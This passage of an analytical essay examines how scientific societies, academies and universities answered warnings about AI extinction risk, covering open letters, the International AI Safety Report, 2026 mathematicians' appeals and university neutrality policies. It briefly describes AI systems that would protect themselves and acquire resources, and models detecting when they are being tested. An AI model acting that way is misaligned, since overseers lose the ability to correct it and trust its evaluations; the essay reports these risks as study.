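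In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) presented the statement for the institute with its own poll, in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure seems to come from a finding that only 5 per cent supported unregulated development, which is not the same as a race to superintelligence.

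The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI among the signatories, but Futurism noted that Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had signed the 2015 research letter but by 2025 thought the dangers were overstated. Shortly before the 2025 statement, he called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AI while building it.

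By July 2026 some company leaders had moved closer to the campaigners. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a statement asking for government help in developing ways to slow AI down if necessary, though they did not commit to slowing down.

### What the societies issued

In April 2023, two weeks after the call for a pause, 19 current, incoming and former AAAI presidents published a letter offering "a balanced perspective". They listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and called for more research and thoughtful regulation. They did not mention a pause, loss of control or extinction. The letter ends by stating that the views belong to the signatories and not necessarily to their institutions, and it urges AAAI itself to do more on safety. Readers could still easily take it for the society's official position, because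 AAAI hosts it and the signatories give their AAAI titles. Selman signed both this letter and the call for a pause, so the two groups were not opposing camps.

The British Computer Society, now called BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, took a clearer position. In June 2023 its staff wrote an open letter to counter "AI doom". The published text begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and adds that AI will be a force for good if people get critical decisions about it right. More than 1,370 people signed, far fewer than signed the call for a pause.

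The BCS letter gives no evidence for its opening claim, though a society needs as much evidence to deny a danger as to assert one. The rest of the letter's opening sentence partly undermines the claim, because if a good outcome depends on the right decisions, readers need to know how bad the wrong ones could be. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, also argued that "licensed and ethical professionals" should build AI. BCS awards professional qualifications, so it had an interest in that remedy, though this does not make the letter insincere.

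In June 2023 the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, issued principles for building and using generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The council recommended that high-risk systems operate only with adequate safeguards, including human oversight, and only where there was agreement that the benefits would greatly outweigh the harms. This was a fairly demanding recommendation, but the council did not say whether AI might escape human control.

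The engineers' society IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019, after several hundred volunteers had worked on it for three years. Drafts included a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence, but the final edition left it out. IEEE stated that the document did not represent its official position, but it turned some of the work into technical standards, which engineers can follow regardless of their views on extinction risk from AI.

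### AAAI's panel of 2025 and its survey

In March 2025 AAAI published a report on 17 subjects by 24 researchers, led by AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. At least five of the researchers, including Horvitz and Selman, had served on the 2009 panel. The chapter on ethics and safety, led by Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, warned that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms" to deal with AI's risks. It also set out the argument that people could lose control of AI. Goals are hard to specify correctly, so a more capable system might pursue the wrong ones, and it would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goals.

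The chapter suggests that societies had been so reserved because AI had been through several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers promised too much. Those who stayed in the field learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did so instead. This habit protected the field from the embarrassment of promising too much again, but it made its societies slow to discuss a danger that lay mostly in the future.

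AAAI (2025) described the findings as the opinions of the panel's members, so the report was an assessment rather than a position statement. The panel also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses, two-thirds from academics and about half from North America. Respondents could choose which subjects to answer, so the results may not represent AAAI's members. On ethics and safety, respondents named misinformation as a pressing concern more often than any other problem.

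The respondents' answers on the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI) attracted the most attention. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy per cent opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed.

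*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of experts, a quarter gave AI only a 30 per cent chance of solving any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The advances of 2026 make the survey look much too cautious about what AI could soon do. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

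The 76 per cent may still be right. They were asked about AGI, which has no agreed test, and about scaling alone, whereas developers have since changed their training methods as well as using more computing power. A system that proves theorems also may not learn from experience or handle the physical world as people do. But the survey is now weak evidence that AGI is far off. If AAAI had adopted the majority's opinion as a position statement, it would probably have had to revise the statement within two years. The same applies to the reassurance that its panel suggested in 2009.

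### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned an assessment of what scientists knew about the risks of general-purpose AI and asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

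The governments could comment, but Bengio and the independent writers decided the report's content. This gave them more freedom over content than the climate scientists of the IPCC, who need governments to approve their summaries for policymakers line by line. The British government's AI Safety Institute provided the staff. The mandate excluded policy recommendations.

Where experts disagreed, the report described their views. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but it does not tell a minister how many experts hold each view or whose reasons are better. Many contributors would have rejected a single estimate, which was the alternative.

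The choice of chairman is open to criticism. The surgeon general's rule for the smoking committee would have excluded Bengio, who had signed both warnings of 2023 and later signed the call for a prohibition. By then, though, it would have been hard to find an equally eminent chairman with no public opinion on AI. The report's senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting forecasts of imminent superintelligence, so its contributors did not all agree with the chairman.

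A yearly report proved too slow for the subject, so the team published two shorter updates in late 2025. The second full edition, in February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts. It reported that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested, which makes pre-release testing less reliable. It also found that existing systems could not yet cause a serious loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

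### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Members must declare conflicts of interest. The panel covers only non-military AI. Like Bengio's group, it is to summarise evidence without telling governments what to do.

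The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The resolution calls for an annual report, with the first due at a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has a broader mandate from the world's governments than the *International AI Safety Report*, but it started without the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

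### Traces in policy

Politicians quoted the one-sentence statement more than the longer texts. Two weeks after its release, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the experts' comparison of AI with nuclear war. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it while calling for a "global panel" on AI, according to The Peninsula (2023). Days earlier, she had told the G20 that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*).

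The clearest evidence of the statement's influence comes from Britain. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in the speech in which he announced the AI Safety Institute and proposed the expert panel that Bengio went on to chair. Few climate statements left such direct evidence. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in May, six days before the statement came out, and they had told him about existential risks. The statement may have given him a respectable source to cite for something he already meant to do.

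The call for a pause had some influence on politicians, though the laboratories ignored it. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message, and promised rules for powerful general-purpose models. Parliament voted for such rules in June. European governments had already begun drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022, so the letter at most made the rules stricter or sped them up.

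The other letters had less visible effect. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles as "guiding values" in a resolution that imposed no duties (AGORA, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023). No government adopted the prohibition proposed in 2025 within the following year. No law or decision is obviously based on the BCS letter or the AAAI presidents' letter.

The *International AI Safety Report* came out less than two weeks before a summit in Paris at which governments talked more about investment than about safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The report had more effect in California, where experts the governor had asked for advice on advanced AI used its classification of risks in June 2025. Legislators drew on the experts' recommendations for SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish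 safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

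## The 2026 appeals by mathematicians and how the academies answered

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (Math Scholar, 2026) explains that the conjecture concerned how to arrange dots so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. Erdős expected a regular grid to do best, but the model found less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs. On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten other problems. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 27 November, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, listed the Riemann hypothesis among the old problems that people had resolved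 with AI's help.

*Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that AI executives were also warning about their own technology and had put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at 10 per cent.

Mathematicians complained that AI companies were harming mathematics and that AI was endangering humanity. Some people made both complaints, but the scientific bodies that answered dealt almost entirely with the first.

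| Date in 2026 | Text | Who spoke | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Leiden Declaration | An international group of researchers, with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement | AI threatens standards of proof, credit and openness in mathematics |
| 11 September | *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* | 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics | AI companies' goals conflict with those of mathematicians |
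| 16 September | Letter to Paul Nurse | 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society | The pace of AI development is alarming for humanity |
| 7 October | Statement on OpenAI's release of results | Association for Human Mathematics | OpenAI disregards the norms of research |

### Harm to mathematics

The Leiden Declaration began at a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025, where about 60 researchers and policymakers discussed the growing number of proofs written partly or wholly by AI. A working group of 17 then spent eight months drafting the 11-page text. According to Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, the drafters mainly wanted researchers to disclose their use of AI, every paper to go through peer review, and universities to receive public funding and legal help because they have to compete with rich companies. They worried that AI makes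 subtle errors that reviewers struggle to find, and that models repeat people's ideas without credit.

Some of the drafters' concerns went beyond mathematics. The Next Web quotes a passage in which they objected that companies were selling some of the resulting models for uses including "warfare, oppression, mass surveillance, and the undermining of democracy". The passage is about harms that people do with AI and does not address people losing control of it.

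More than 1,500 scientists eventually signed, according to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*. The International Mathematical Union's endorsement made the open letter an institution's position too, so it matters how well the text has held up. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reported that the signatories warned governments especially not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical abilities. A minister who took this advice in June would have been badly surprised by those abilities in September. The drafters had partly allowed for such changes by stating that they were describing technology and practice as of May 2026, according to Wadham College's *The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is published*. Their requests about credit and disclosure did not depend on AI being weak. Ursula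 Martin, an Oxford professor quoted in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, made another argument that did not depend on this, that publicity about AI should not lead people to think mathematics is only about solving famous problems.

The Fields medallists made a similar argument three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement. They wrote that solving problems is a means to "conceptual understanding and insight", and that the "mass production" of true-or-false answers could damage the conditions that produce new ideas. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) counted more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The medallists borrowed the word "misalignment" from AI safety, where it usually describes a system whose goals differ from its builders', and applied it to the companies. They also connected the two problems, describing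 the trouble in mathematics as part of "broader alignment issues" affecting other professions and society as a whole (quoted in Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

In the same week, some mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning before the Navier-Stokes result. Naomi Sweeting of MIT, one of the first to sign the medallists' declaration, told Howlett that many people had come to see the relationship between mathematics and AI companies as "both harmful and short-sighted". Like the atomic scientists of 1945, the founders created a new body, so they did not commit any existing society to their cause.

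### Why some mathematicians declined to sign

Timothy Gowers, who also holds a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the medallists' declaration and accepted that mathematics faced a crisis. But he explained in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that he could not accept its account of what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others value problems mainly as a way to reach understanding. Gowers thought that the field had benefited from having both, and that the declaration implied that people like him had the wrong temperament. He also feared that mathematicians would become "bitterly divided". He had not signed the Leiden Declaration either, and had instead set out his own position in a blog post. Jacob Tsimerman, whose views Gowers described as very close to his own, also did not sign the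 medallists' text.

Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but had never paid him. He added that AI's success had removed one of the main reasons for his research at Cambridge, on getting computers to prove theorems by imitating how people do it. Readers could suspect him of bias in either direction, but his argument does not depend on his motives. The medallists had tried to defend mathematics by defining its purpose, which mathematicians disagree about. People can sign a text about danger to humanity without agreeing on why anyone should prove theorems.

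Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, also criticised the declaration, predicting that it would "not age well". He argued that mathematicians had already accepted computer-assisted proofs, as well as arguments thousands of pages long that no single person fully absorbs. Nguyen's employer builds AI systems, but the examples are real. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists that understanding matters most but found their text naive. Doğan wrote that companies were never likely to share mathematicians' goals, and that it was strange to blame machines for producing many papers when universities had spent decades rewarding people for doing the same.

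Doğan had complained about something mathematicians could change themselves. In October, 32 of them met at Harvard and recommended changing how departments hire and reward people, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They said some of their proposals could be used immediately.

### The letter to Paul Nurse

The letter of 16 September opened with "extreme concern" about how fast AI was developing and what this could mean for humanity. Its 42 signatories were all fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society. A second page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), invited other mathematicians to add their support. Times Higher Education counted almost 200 names by the next day, and Luckhurst reported in November that another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the letter. Those endorsements show support within the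 discipline, but only the original 42 made the appeal as members of the academy.

The signatories' main evidence came from their own field. They wrote that within three months, the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions. This probably overstates the speed a little, because three months before the letter was mid-June, and an OpenAI model had already refuted Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in May. The signatories may have been thinking of the models that most mathematicians could use at the time. The change was very fast either way, but if the Royal Society had adopted the three-month claim, critics could easily have found the error.

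The Ukrainian summary *Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ* (Kovalenko, 2026) sets out the rest of the case. According to the summary, AI systems already match leading mathematicians in many areas and may well overtake them soon. Such fast progress in mathematics is a reason to expect fast progress in other technical fields, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, the development of biological and chemical agents, and targeted disinformation. The summary concludes that nobody should dismiss warnings about AI as exaggeration, because if people recognise the danger only when it is obvious to everyone, it will be too late to respond.

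The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to other fields. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the attempts that worked. Cybersecurity is similar because a program can quickly check whether an attack succeeded. But making a biological weapon involves slow laboratory work, and nobody can measure the effect of a disinformation campaign within minutes. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about some of the dangers on the list and much weaker evidence about others. It also does not settle whether people could control a system that was better than them at all these things.

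The signatories asked the society to publicly recognise the situation as an emergency and to use its authority to convey this to the government and the media. Kovalenko notes that they did not propose a moratorium or any particular regulation. Leaving out remedies made the appeal easier to sign, as it had for the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. It also left the society to work out what should be done, which was the harder question and the one its fellows were most likely to disagree on.

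### Independence and Terence Tao

Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, announced the letter in a post titled *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026). He noted that people often ask whether warnings about AI are just hype from the companies. Mathematicians, he wrote, "can see independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is worrying, perhaps more clearly than other scientists can.

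He had a good point about independence. Anyone with enough expertise can check a proof without trusting the company that released it, whereas outsiders often have to take a company's word about what its systems can do. Readers cannot tell from a proof, however, how much computing power the company used, how many attempts failed or how much people helped. Jim Portegies, one of the mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, complained to Sloman that companies often keep such details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

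To support the claim of independence, the organisers accepted no signatures from people with significant ties to AI companies. This excluded Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician. Tao published Green's post on his blog and wrote in a note above it that he supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. The surgeon general's committee on smoking, by contrast, had excluded people with strong public opinions.

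Both rules remove one reason for distrust, but they also exclude some well-informed people. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only months earlier. By September he was writing that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". A reader might find this change of mind more persuasive than another signature from a long-standing critic. The organisers lost little, because Tao explained in his note both what he thought and why his name was missing.

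The rule also covered only one kind of interest. AI threatens to devalue the skill mathematicians have built their careers on, and people who feel threatened by a technology may find it easier to believe that it threatens everyone. Nobody has shown that this influenced the 42, but their statement in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that they had no significant involvement with AI companies does not rule it out. An academy would have needed to consult scientists from other fields before adopting their view.

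### The Royal Society's meeting and note

On 29 October, six weeks after the letter, the Royal Society held a meeting called Mathematics in the Age of AI. Green and another Oxford mathematician, Jon Keating, organised it. Luckhurst found standing room only, with about 300 people at the society's London headquarters and another 700 online. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that Green opened by saying that mathematics might be heading for a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat". The organisers wanted to find a "constructive path". The programme also included recent results in number theory.

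The society published a summary note on 16 November. Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on an American blog, reproduces the society's description of the meeting and the note. Participants at the meeting discussed how mathematicians might use AI to find and check proofs, why human understanding still matters, and what automated proofs mean for publishing, recognition and young researchers. The description does not mention extinction, loss of control or an emergency. The society said the note reflected "the range of views expressed", so it was not a position statement, even on mathematics.

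By early December, the society had apparently not published a formal reply from Nurse to the signatories, or any position of its own on whether AI endangers humanity. The 42 signatories had asked for a warning. The society instead hosted a debate, the weakest form of speech open to an academy, and it was mainly about the other complaint, harm to mathematics. Luckhurst thought it "unclear" whether a conference was the response the signatories had in mind. But Green, who had announced the letter, also organised the meeting, so the society did not simply impose the change of subject on its critics.

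There is a reasonable case for starting with a meeting about the future of mathematics. The letter came from mathematicians alone, and the society's fellows include scientists from many fields who might judge the danger differently. When 43 fellows complained about its climate guide in 2010, the society only had to revise a published text, whereas this time it would have had to adopt a new position on a disputed forecast. But such a meeting does not help the society assess that forecast. It could have appointed a panel to assess the signatories' evidence on AI capabilities and ask how far it applies outside mathematics. The US National Academies completed a review of climate evidence in about six weeks in 2025, though they were updating findings on a much better-studied subject.

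The society's description of its purpose makes silence harder to defend. In the Anniversary Day Address that Curry quoted, Nurse said the society "uses its influence to ensure science is used for the benefit of humanity". A body that claims this role can hardly say the question is outside its remit, though it need not agree with the 42. If it has considered the evidence and found it insufficient, it could publish that conclusion.

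In his blog post, Richard DeMillo called the note a sign of "widespread institutional acknowledgment" of a problem he had been writing about, although the society had said only that the note captured some of the points people made. Readers may therefore credit an institution with the views of its guests even when the institution is cautious.

### The US National Academies and other societies

A week after the letter, the US National Academies published an account of their own role. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, noted that worries about the newest models had been dominating the headlines, and listed what the Academies had produced:

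- In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences convened experts on how scientists can use AI responsibly in research.
- In 2025 the Academies published a report on AI and the future of work.
- Another 2025 report reviewed AI's benefits and risks in biotechnology, and called for monitoring and other measures against misuse.
- In 2026 a rapid consultation with experts concluded that AI would raise cybersecurity risks in the near term, but could strengthen security in the long run with enough investment and coordination.

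Neil Shubin, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, called AI a transformational technology and said the Academies were looking for ways to explore how people could pursue it "safely and for the benefit of all". Neither he nor Kearney took a position on extinction or loss of control.

The list is still a better answer to part of the mathematicians' letter than the Royal Society's meeting was. The signatories had named cyberattacks and biological agents among the dangers, and the Academies had assessed both. An academy that studies one danger at a time can choose experts on it and reach conclusions that others can check. But no panel is responsible for the danger that cuts across the subjects, that people might lose control of a system able to do all these things. That September the Academies were also under threat of losing federal money, which may have made their leaders cautious,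 though nothing in their account suggests it.

The mathematical societies limited their statements to mathematics. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications posted the announcement on its website, which does not amount to adopting the declaration. Brune and van Erven warned Dutch mathematicians against both "uncritical enthusiasm" and "defensive alarm" in a discussion of the future of research and teaching. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computing Machinery do not appear to have issued a position statement in 2026 on whether people might lose control of AI, though their members know far more than mathematicians about how these systems work.

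A rule that limits a society's statements to its own field can explain why mathematicians' bodies kept to mathematics, but not why the computing societies said little, since the behaviour of AI systems is their subject. The computing societies may have been waiting for their members to agree, and the 2025 AAAI survey suggests that the members did not.

### Advice to OpenAI and the dispute over working with it

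Some mathematicians tried to influence the companies directly. OpenAI had approached several of them about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist. They take no payment, promise to publish their recommendations and will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. They have no power over what a company does. The group first took on the narrow task of advising OpenAI on how to release a large number of results that its internal model had produced.

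OpenAI released more than 700 files on 6 October. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) responded the next day in a statement from its communications working group. According to AHM (2026), the advisers had opened their first statement by saying that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all. The association accused OpenAI of using the advisers to give itself legitimacy while ignoring their central advice, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

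MIT's president had made a similar charge against the managers of missile defence in the 1980s. An adviser without power always runs this risk, and publishing the advice is the best protection, because outsiders can then see when a company ignores it. The association was partly unfair to OpenAI, because the results already existed when the company asked for help. By then it could follow only advice about how to release them and whether to run such tests again. The association did not say whether OpenAI had followed the group's recommendations on the release.

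Mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard two weeks later, on 22 and 23 October. Instead of a boycott, they recommended "sustained partnerships" among the three sectors, guided by mathematicians, to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. Safety appears in only one of their seven main recommendations, and the other six concern how mathematicians work and train their successors. Participants from industry were unlikely to recommend that mathematicians stop working with industry, so their recommendations are not good evidence of what the profession as a whole wants.

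Harvard restricts official statements but still allows conferences and policy advice from research centres. The Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications could therefore hold the meeting and publish recommendations for government and industry without the university endorsing them.

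## Arguments for and against taking a position on AI risk

Universities wrote their neutrality policies after disputes over wars and politics, so applying them to AI risk means interpreting general wording. The policies make exceptions for threats to a university's mission, matters within its institutional expertise, and its own conduct, and the case for issuing an extinction warning is different under each. Scientific societies and academies have fewer formal rules. They have to decide what their members know about the danger and whether their members agree.

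### A danger to everyone and the mission exception

The Kalven Committee's *Report on the University's Role in Political and Social Action* (1967) makes an exception to neutrality for threats to the university's mission, but the exception fits AI risk badly, because an AI system that escaped human control would not be attacking free inquiry in particular. Under the test in Heterodox Academy's *How Universities Can Take Stands Under Policies of Institutional Neutrality*, measures that make it harder for universities to enrol foreign students qualify because they hurt universities in particular, while changes in interest rates do not because they affect everyone. Human extinction would also affect everyone. One can reply that no university could teach if everybody were dead, but the same is true of nuclear war and pandemics, and an exception that covered them all would leave little of the neutrality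 rule.

The model policy in Heterodox Academy's *Extraordinary U* lets leaders explain what an issue means for their campus if it directly affects the institution's mission. Chatbots have changed how students write essays, so a president could officially warn about chatbots but not about extinction. This result seems odd because the rule depends on whether a university has special standing to address a question, not on how serious the danger is. *Higher education's essential role in preparing humanity for the artificial intelligence revolution*, a 2023 statement of principles, stays close to that standard. It discusses teaching and digital literacy, and only links to the one-sentence statement on extinction and the call for a pause.

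In *Institutional Neutrality Is a Copout* (2025), John Jenkins, a former president of the University of Notre Dame, rejects neutrality altogether and wants colleges to speak "with their own true voices". That is easier for a Catholic university, whose members know its commitments when they join, than for a public one.

### Whose expertise counts

Harvard University's exception for expertise covers only the running of a university. Under its guidance, even a dean who had studied AI safety for thirty years should presume that the public would take any warning they gave about AI as official. A research centre could recommend AI policies, but its report could not rely on "appeals to the views of other groups", such as the signatures on an open letter.

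Michigan's regents adopted a stricter rule in October 2024, which bars deans, directors and department heads from speaking for their units on any political or social issue unless the statement directly relates to "internal governance". They may still speak as scholars if they make clear that they are not speaking for the university. In The University Record's *Regent remarks regarding institutional neutrality at U-M* (2024), one regent said that experts should be the ones in public debate and that "It's not up to chairs, deans or administrators" to argue on the university's behalf. At Dartmouth, by contrast, a computer science department could vote on a warning about AI risk and publish it with the vote count.

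| Possible action | Kalven Report | Harvard | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president warns of extinction in the university's name | No, on an ordinary reading | No | No |
| The computer science department issues the same warning | Departments not mentioned | No | No |
| A research centre recommends AI policies | Centres not mentioned | Yes, if it relies on evidence | Probably only in the authors' own names |
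| The university opposes a law limiting its AI research | Yes, if the law threatens free inquiry | Yes | Probably, since the law would affect how it governs itself |
| The university sells AI shares because of the danger | Only in an exceptional case | The rule covers only statements | The rule covers only statements |
| The university hosts a debate | Yes, and it has a duty to provide a forum | Yes | Yes |

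The three policies agree on an official extinction warning and differ mostly on what a university does with its own staff and money.

### AI companies' money in universities

A university that says nothing about AI still buys it, takes research money from the companies that make it, and may own shares in them. Silke-Maria Weineck, a Michigan professor, objected to neutrality in general during the debate over the regents' rule. She argued that every contentious political issue touches internal governance at a university of Michigan's size, and said, "Neutrality is impossible when you have to make a choice" (quoted by ArcaMax).

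Contracts are the most visible link between universities and AI companies. Arizona State University gives its staff a version of ChatGPT through a partnership with OpenAI, according to The EDU Ledger's *Universities Are Betting Big on AI — and Some Are Already Cashing In*. The University of Michigan held an event called "Everything That Is Wrong About AI" in April 2026, and its staff used a university chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model to help write *AI Summit Explores Challenges and Opportunities for “Leaders and Best”* (2026).

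The investments are larger and less visible. The University of Michigan invested $20 million in OpenAI before ChatGPT existed. Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company gave the stake a target value of $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI*. That is about 11 per cent of the university's $17.9 billion endowment, though the EDU Ledger warns that the target may be only a placeholder. By 2024, Michigan had also committed $180 million to a venture fund led by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) learned of some of these holdings only through a freedom-of-information request. Harvard's endowment disclosed a $2.2 billion stake in SpaceX, which also develops AI (Lorin, 2026, *Harvard fund discloses $2.2 billion stake in Musk’s SpaceX*).

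Universities have an understandable reason to take such risks. The state supplied 78 per cent of Michigan's general budget in 1960 and 12 per cent in 2025, and the endowment helps to fill the gap. But readers would be right to discount a statement from Michigan that AI is safe, because the university has a financial interest in AI. A warning would be more credible than usual, because it could lower the value of the university's own shares. Michigan has both principled and financial reasons to stay silent, so outsiders cannot tell which of them explains its silence.

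Whether such a university should sell its AI shares is part of the old dispute over the corporate exception. George Stigler would have judged the shares purely as an investment. The law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff argue against selling in *University Trustees Should Say No to Divestment* (2026). Chicago refused to sell shares over Darfur, and if it made no exception for killings already under way, it is unlikely to make one for a disputed forecast. Harvard sold its tobacco shares because of a "substantial and unjustified risk of harm". That reason could cover AI, but only if the risk is unjustified, and AI has benefits that cigarettes lack. Selling would also have little effect on OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in a single funding round in March 2026.

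Disclosure is a smaller step and does not require a university to take a view on extinction. The case for neutrality does not support refusing even to "scrutinize" investments, though the AAUP observes that some people stretch neutrality that far. Professors who debate AI in public can hardly account for their employer's financial interest if they have to learn about it from a court case.

In June 2025 Dutch academics asked their universities to go much further. In an open letter, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), Olivia Guest, Iris van Rooij and others compared the technology industry to "the tobacco and petroleum industries". They asked university boards to reconsider financial ties with AI companies and made five further demands:

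- Resist adding AI to university software.
- Ban it for student assignments.
- Stop repeating the industry's hype.
- Protect the freedom of staff to apply these principles in their own work.
- Keep scholarly discussion of AI free of conflicts of interest from industry funding.

All of these concern what a university itself does, so boards under the strictest neutrality policy could consider them. In the letter, however, the signatories wrote as if they spoke for an institution ("As an educational institution, we cannot condone" uncritical use of AI), although they had signed as individuals and no institution had adopted the text.

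The comparison with tobacco is strongest on research funding. Guest recalled that cigarette companies had used university research they had funded to defend their products, and van Rooij warned that industry funding could distort AI research in the same way (quoted in *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*). The American Medical Association's grants show how this can happen. The comparison is weaker on the danger of the product. Cigarette companies denied for decades that their product killed people, while the heads of several AI companies have signed a warning that theirs might. The Dutch signatories were also worried mainly about learning and critical thought, and claimed that the technologies "do not have the advertised capacities". The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim look badly out of date. It is also hard to reconcile with warnings of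 AI risk, which depend on the technology becoming very capable. The request about conflicts of interest makes sense whether or not the technology is that capable.

### Hosting the question at Michigan

The University of Michigan scheduled an event called "Will AI End Humanity?" for the afternoon of 29 October 2026. Its *U-M AI Summit Series* page advertised scholars with "sharply different perspectives" and "the strongest arguments on multiple sides". The dean of the medical school was to chair a panel on whether extinction was a real risk or hype. Ravi Pendse, the university's head of information technology, was to chair another on who should shape AI's future.

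The panel format let individuals say things the university could not. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist on the first panel, had told a local radio station six weeks earlier that AI's threat to humanity was legitimate (MacGregor, 2026, *W.K. Kellogg Professor at University of Michigan says AI threat to humanity*). Because Pendse is an executive officer, the regents' rule bars him from saying so on the university's behalf, but not from asking the question.

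Organisers still make choices that affect what an audience concludes. The first panel's subtitle, "Existential Risk or Unrealistic Hype?", leaves little room for the view that extinction is unlikely but worth preventing. The listed speakers studied law, philosophy, psychology, business and how people use computers, and none of their biographies mentioned research on controlling advanced AI. The programme included universities' responsibilities as a topic but did not mention the stake in OpenAI. These choices don't amount to taking sides, but the audience would have learned more if the speakers had included an AI safety specialist and the programme had disclosed the stake.

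Lena Holmberg's *Universities need to take the AI debate beyond the campus* (2026), written for the European University Association, suggests that universities may need to act less as "producers of final answers" and more as places that help others interpret uncertain evidence. The International Association of Universities' *The Value of Universities in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach by printing letters of advice to university leaders signed by 34 professors. This division of labour is reasonable for a university, provided that some other body eventually weighs the evidence.

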